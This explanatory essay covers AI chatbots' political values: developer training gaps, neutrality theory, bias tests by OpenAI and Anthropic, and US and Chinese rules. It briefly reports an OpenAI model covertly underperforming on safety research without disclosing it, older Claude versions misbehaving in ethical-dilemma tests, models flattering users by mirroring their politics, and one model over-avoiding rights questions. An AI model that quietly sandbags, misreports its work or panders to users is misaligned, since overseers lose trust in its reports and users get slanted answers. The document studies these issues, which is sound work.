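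A model's answers also depend on who is asking. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, reports on a Brazilian study of 21 models, all of which shifted their language towards the user's position. A test that includes no information about the user measures a sort of default behaviour, which may be rare in long conversations with people who have made their views clear.

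A preference is probably real if it persists when researchers reword the questions, allow free answers and use a different judge. Qwen's preference for China in border disputes passes most of these tests. A single percentage from one questionnaire is very weak evidence of what a chatbot will write for its users.

### What makers state, what they train for and what they get

A company can publish a document describing how its model should behave, but the values stated there may differ from the values it trains for, which depend on the examples, ratings and algorithms it uses. The values the model shows in use can differ from both. For instance, a company might promise honesty but hire raters who prefer confident answers, and end up with a model that bluffs. The document would be sincere, and the training would have worked as designed, since it taught the model what the raters rewarded.

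Bhatia and colleagues' datasets illustrate a gap between the values developers state and the ones they train for, because developers who wanted obedient assistants also trained for opinions on immigration. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) examines the gap between what the company trains for and what a model does. It reports experiments on older versions of the chatbot Claude, which sometimes misbehaved in a test using fictional ethical dilemmas. Training directly on similar dilemmas improved scores on the test but not in separate audits. Training Claude to advise *other people* about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

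Some of the training carried over to situations quite unlike the training examples, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to follow its maker's stated values. The result also shows that a good test score can be misleading, because a company that had trained on the dilemmas and checked only the matching test would have wrongly believed that it had succeeded.

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment by people who see the training at first hand, not an experiment, but it is consistent with the part of the earlier experiment that failed. OpenAI likewise reported in *Covert underperformance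 on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

On the intention account, each of these gaps is a reason to doubt that the model embodies its maker's stated value. The model may also have acquired values that nobody designed into it, which van de Poel warned can happen in systems that learn.

In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), the AI researcher Samuel Bowman argued that models need not express the values of their creators or of the web text they learned from. A model that has only been pretrained tends to echo its corpus, but developers can steer it away from that with further training. Outsiders can influence what developers steer towards, so the result need not match the developers' own values either.

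Bowman's claim that language models need not express their makers' values is modest, and the later evidence supports it. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that quietly does poor work. Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to remove its censorship, which shows that a second company can change values that the first one put in. Buyl and colleagues do not refute Bowman, since models can tend to resemble the places they come from without having to.

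Bowman's conclusion has held up better than the argument for it, which assumed that developers have considerable control over which values a model expresses. Qwen's large shift shows that post-training can be powerful, but leanings from pretraining can survive it, and a model that behaves well in one setting may not do so in another. So models sometimes differ from their makers because the makers chose other values for them, as Bowman expected, and sometimes because the makers failed to instil the values they chose. The second possibility weakens the hopeful part of the argument, because even if the public helped write a chatbot's principles, it would still have to check whether the chatbot follows them.

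## Building chatbots that treat political views evenly

Some companies now promise that their chatbots will not take sides in politics, whatever leanings their staff or training data might have. This kind of neutrality is even-handedness, or treating competing political or moral views alike. Political philosophers have long argued about whether a state can be neutral in this sense, and their distinctions are also useful for thinking about chatbots.

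### Aim, justification and effect

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished several kinds of neutrality in *Political Liberalism* (1993). A state is neutral in *aim* if it does nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine (roughly, an overall view of life and morality) over another. It is neutral in *effect* if its actions don't make people more likely to adopt one doctrine than another. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible in practice, because any constitution leads some ways of life to spread and others to fade. A policy is neutral in *justification* if the reasons for it don't depend on the claim that one way of living is better than the rest. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that these ideas about states also apply to AI developers.

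Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether sixteen-year-olds should be allowed to vote, and it gives three arguments on each side, equally long and well put. If its developers trained it to answer this way because they didn't want to favour either side, the answer is neutral in aim. It may still not be neutral in effect. If most users had heard only the arguments against, the arguments for will be new to them, and support for votes at sixteen may rise.

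Whether the answer is neutral in justification depends on why the developers wanted to stay out of the dispute, which a user cannot tell from the answer itself. The developers might think a company should not settle the dispute. Or they might think people who make up their own minds live better than people who follow a church or a party, a view about the good life that some religious traditions reject.

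A chatbot can also be neutral in effect but not in aim, if its developers train it to promote one side but it persuades nobody.

### Whether political neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Their argument that no AI system can achieve it has roughly five premises:

1. Neutrality affirms values of its own, such as tolerance and civility.
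2. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are a political position too.
3. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can fully check whether a system is neutral, because effects are uncertain and intentions are hard to discern.
5. Training data and the people who rate answers are biased, and a model's output is partly random.

The premise about tolerance does show that a chatbot presenting both sides of every argument can't be neutral towards someone who thinks heretics deserve no hearing. But the chatbot may still be neutral between supporters and opponents of letting sixteen-year-olds vote, since both can accept tolerance. Fisher and colleagues allow for this when they concede that neutrality of justification may be possible if one accepts that it rests on values such as tolerance.

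The premise about the centre is a bigger problem for governments than for chatbots. A government has to set some voting age, and if it chose seventeen as a compromise, both camps could object. A chatbot doesn't have to recommend an age. If it describes the arguments for sixteen and for eighteen and endorses neither, it hasn't adopted the middle position. The premise therefore only rules out endorsing a compromise as a way of being neutral.

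Silence is a harder case. Fisher and colleagues cite the argument that staying neutral in an international conflict often benefits the stronger nation. Whether a chatbot's silence has a similar effect depends on the circumstances, such as what else its users read, and on the baseline used for comparison. Silence changes nothing relative to public opinion before the chatbot existed, but it leaves the weaker side worse off than a debate in which both sides get an equal hearing. People who disagree about the baseline will disagree about whether an answer was neutral in effect, and no measurement can settle that disagreement. Together with Rawls's doubts, this makes a fairly convincing case that complete neutrality of effect is unachievable.

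The remaining premises show only that neutrality is difficult. Whether a system is neutral is a separate question from whether anyone can prove it, as Miller pointed out against Pitt in the case of embodied values. Researchers can also get evidence about neutrality by randomly assigning people to different chatbots and comparing their opinions afterwards. Fisher and colleagues describe completely removing biased data as an unsolved research challenge, which does not mean it is impossible. They also note that a model that is neutral on average can be biased in a particular answer. That is true, but a single answer that leans one way doesn't show that the model is biased overall, just as a single toss landing heads doesn't show that a coin is unfair.

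So the argument rules out neutrality towards every possible view, and probably complete neutrality of effect. It leaves open whether a chatbot can treat a particular list of rival views alike by a particular measure. But somebody has to write the list and choose the measure, and those choices can favour one side, as Phillips-Brown's newspaper found when it tried to be even between candidates and also between parties.

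### Eight ways of getting closer

Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they describe eight ways to approximate it:

| Applies to | Approximation | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | **Refusal** | The chatbot declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
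| One answer | **Avoidance** | The chatbot gives related information instead | It may confuse users or hint at a view |
| One answer | **Reasonable pluralism** | The chatbot presents all reasonable views | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | **Output transparency** | The chatbot labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| One system | **Uniform neutrality** | The chatbot answers everyone in the same way | It ignores what individual users need |
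| One system | **Reflective neutrality** | The chatbot mirrors each user's own bias | It may reinforce that bias |
| One system | **System transparency** | The developer publishes the system's known leanings | The leanings remain |
| All systems | **Neutrality through diversity** | Chatbots with different leanings compete | Users get contradictory and sometimes unsafe answers |

The question about votes at sixteen shows how the first three differ. A chatbot that refuses might reply that it doesn't discuss voting ages. This reply is clear and favours neither side, but it doesn't help a pupil preparing for a school debate. Refusing is also unfair if the chatbot writes a speech for one side but not the other. It can do harm if the user only wanted to know whether she was old enough to vote.

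A chatbot that avoids the question might say that most countries let people vote at eighteen, while Austria allows it at sixteen. That reply may still hint at an answer. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that, when asked how much of a budget should go to schools, replies that the current share is 30 per cent, which some users will take as approval of that figure. Similarly, "most countries" makes eighteen sound normal, and leaving those words out would make sixteen sound more common than it is.

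To present several reasonable views, the chatbot could explain that many sixteen-year-olds work and pay tax, and that they will live longest with the results of an election. It could add that most of them still depend on their parents and teachers, who might sway their votes. But some people would raise the voting age to twenty-one, and others would abolish it or give parents extra votes on behalf of their children. Rawls deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague, so the developers have to decide for themselves which of these views to include. If they include them all, the answer becomes long and tiring. On questions where the evidence favours one side, giving each side equal space can make a weak case look as credible as a strong one.

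Fisher and colleagues rate each approximation on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and how much control it gives the user. None does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user control. They define it as

$$M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$$

which means that the system's answer $M$ to a question $x$ should be about the same whether the system has the information $K$ or $L$ about the person asking. For example, it should explain how to register to vote equally well to people in liberal and conservative states.

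Reflective neutrality requires nearly the opposite. It takes its name from therapists who repeat a patient's thoughts back without judging them. A chatbot that agrees with everyone treats all users alike, but it doesn't treat their views evenly, because each user hears only one. The Brazilian study that La Banca described suggests that developers may also produce this behaviour unintentionally.

The definition of neutrality through diversity requires only that the answers of different systems vary by more than some threshold. If half of all chatbots were far left and half were centrist, their answers would vary widely, but nobody on the right would find a chatbot that shared their views. A better definition would also require the variation to match the range of public opinion or some other standard of balance.

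Fisher and colleagues also checked which approximations existing models used. On questions of political opinion, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views 99.3 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in 20.8 per cent of its answers. On questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 68.8 per cent of the time and avoided the question 16.7 per cent. The researchers counted this as too cautious because they had decided in advance that questions about universal rights deserve a direct answer. That decision is a moral one, even though few people would want a chatbot to present both sides of slavery. Every test of even-handedness needs a similar judgement about which questions are open.

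GPT-4o, which came closest to the researchers' preferred behaviour, also labelled all the answers, including its own. Two people checked a small sample of the labels, with 75 per cent agreement.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their chatbots

According to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". To test for it, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, five for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. On immigration, for instance, one question accuses the government of paying for racist militarisation of the border, and another describes the country as being invaded. A language model, GPT-5 thinking, then graded each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults:

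- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side when several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for just one
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

OpenAI reports that bias was rare and mild. The worst bias scores for its older models were 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones.

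OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses unrelated to politics, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, nearly a tenth of those could show signs of bias and the estimate would still be correct. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions.

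*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that compares a model's answers to two requests on the same subject from opposite political sides, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policies. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were similarly helpful, deep and well supported by evidence. A model would score low if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

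| Model | Even-handedness | Did it have a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

Claude's system prompt (its operator's instructions) included a request to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic found that such prompts can make an appreciable difference, so this difference may account for some or all of the gap between Claude and GPT-5. Llama's low score is harder to explain this way, because Llama did have its system prompt.

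All of these models now have successors, so the methods matter more than the scores. The two companies measure different things. If a chatbot enthusiastically agreed with every user, Anthropic might well find the two answers in each pair equally helpful and give it a high score for even-handedness, while OpenAI would penalise it for amplifying the user's slant.

Both tests also depend on value judgements. OpenAI requires balance only where several "legitimate" views exist, so somebody has to decide which questions qualify. Anthropic looks for evidence of similar strength on both sides. A model asked to argue that vaccines cause autism, and then that they don't, could meet that standard only by misrepresenting the research. Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for "most viewpoints" on request, so the company has to decide which ones to exclude.

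Anthropic's method rewards a willingness to argue for either side, so a model that wrote equally good propaganda for both parties could do very well. Even-handedness in this sense is closer to being equally usable for any purpose than to staying out of politics. Yet Anthropic has trained Claude not to produce rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views or serve as propaganda. Developers who want a model that argues for either side but avoids propaganda have to decide how propaganda differs from a persuasive essay. Anthropic has also trained Claude to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views, which is itself a position about how to discuss social change.

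Grading with a language model makes the results more consistent but not necessarily right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar test, but the two models may make the same mistakes. Their disagreements were partly over what counts as an answer. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The gap between the two graders was largest for Llama 4.

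Anthropic acknowledges that its test mainly covers American politics, examines only single answers to short prompts, and gives every topic equal weight. It also notes that fewer models will pass a test that compares more aspects of an answer, so it chose what it considered a reasonable compromise. Similarly, OpenAI found that even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate objectivity did not get a bias score of zero. A small bias score is therefore weak evidence of a slant that anyone would notice.

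The companies' standards also don't cover everything people build with their models. Businesses can configure Claude in their products to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. So a campaign group's chatbot may argue for the group's cause even if its underlying model is even-handed by default.

### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that sets two principles for the language models US federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally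 encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless users ask for those judgements or can easily find out about them.

According to the order, one AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images because its makers had trained it to put DEI ahead of accuracy. Trump defended the order by saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, as Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order contains a better defence, which is that the government should hesitate to regulate private chatbots but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. A public body has good reason to avoid a tool that misrepresents history.

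Critics doubt that the order is neutral. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* questions what freedom from "dogmas such as DEI" means in practice, since it surely can't mean that algorithms have to favour discrimination. The order names only one side's ideology as a dogma. It also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI in AI. If an official asked a chatbot for the research on discrimination in hiring, an accurate answer would probably have to discuss unconscious bias, so the order's truth-seeking principle might require what its ideological neutrality principle seems to forbid.

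The ban on *intentionally* encoding judgements requires neutrality of aim. A company would arguably comply if it left its model with whatever slant the model had picked up in pretraining. If the company noticed the slant and trained the model to correct it, that would be a deliberate judgement about politics, and the company would have more to justify.

In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The guidance restates both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model, user guides and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for system prompts, bias test results and details of any changes made to comply with another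 government's rules, but should avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable. This is mostly what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a weakness because the results of the companies' own tests depend heavily on what they choose to count. But the alternative is for officials to decide which answers are biased, which would worry critics of the order even more.

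The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, drafted a standard contract clause for AI. Technology companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the summer draft, and its "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed points, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final version removed most mentions of those principles, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time.

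Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah". She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the change reflected how unworkable the requirement had been, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears it could become a pretext for rejecting vendors. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political abuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

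The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, a change that an agency can make before formal rulemaking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the procedure. The formal rulemaking is still to come. The executive order remains in place, and contractors must still supply documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request.

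### China's requirement to uphold socialist values

China's government requires chatbot providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" rather than be neutral about its political system. The requirement is in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The measures also prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. They require steps to prevent discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief or sex, and to make generated content more accurate and reliable. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whereas the American order covers only what federal agencies buy.

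China's official list of core socialist values has twelve items, including prosperity, democracy, freedom, equality, justice and patriotism. Most Americans would approve of nearly all of them. Requiring chatbots to uphold these values is still partisan, because the Communist Party decides what they mean and which criticisms of the state violate them.

In 2024 a Chinese standards committee turned these rules into tests. Developers had to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should not. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second limit means that a chatbot can't comply by avoiding every question about China. Like the American companies' tests, these penalise excessive caution, but the state's security rules determine which questions are off limits.

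The Measures say that the state gives equal weight to development and security. A defender could add that every government restricts some content and that China at least states which values it wants. Critics consider the requirement censorship. DeepSeek's silence about the Tiananmen Square massacre supports them, because a user who asks what happened in 1989 wants a fact, not a political opinion. Disclosing a restriction also doesn't help a user who can't tell which facts an answer omits.

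In *From tech wars to tech culture wars*, the political scientists Pascal König and Julia Rone (2026) distinguish two things that governments and companies do in these disputes. *Values shaping* is a deliberate attempt to influence which values an AI system expresses. *Values signaling* is the use of the values in AI systems for political purposes, for instance to show supporters where one stands. The two don't always go together. The name "Preventing Woke AI" is a strong signal, and it has stayed the same while the GSA's contract terms have become milder. China's rules seem to do a good deal of shaping, since developers have to pass tests based on them.

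Companies send signals too. Anthropic writes that it wants people across the political spectrum to *see* Claude as fair, and publishing a test of political bias helps with that, whether or not the test changes the model. This is no reason to dismiss the tests, especially since Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions so that others can check them. But König and Rone's distinction explains why people may fight hard over the wording of a rule that would change few of a chatbot's answers.

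### What a slanted chatbot does to its users

Much of the concern about slant assumes that chatbots can change people's political views, and experiments show that they can when they openly try to. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The main reason seems to be that AI supplies more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that seven models, tested on 19,145 people, were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, although Claude and Grok had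 scored almost the same for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. So a model that is equally willing to argue for either side can still be a powerful tool for whichever side uses it.

Slant in ordinary use is harder to notice, and its effect appears to be much smaller. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

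Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot's effect was therefore close to neutral, even though its aim was not. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because they assign people to persuasive conversations, which a chatbot can't force anyone to have in real life.

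This is good evidence about occasional, hidden slant on one subject, but weaker evidence about people who discuss politics with a chatbot every day, or about subjects on which people have no view yet, such as a little-known local candidate. The covert chatbot also argued against each person's existing view, so it pushed people on opposite sides in opposite directions. A chatbot with a fixed slant would push everyone the same way, and a shift of even 1 point among its users could matter in a close election.

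The result also suggests that even-handedness matters most when people ask a chatbot directly about politics. A voter who asks which party has the better tax plan is starting something much closer to the open conversation than to the covert one, so a one-sided answer could sway the voter more than months of slanted asides. Labelling the answer as biased may not be enough, since Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias.

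Slant can also affect whether people trust a chatbot. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. Prompting could make many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the neutral answers. But Fisher and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views, so training on users' ratings could work against even-handedness.
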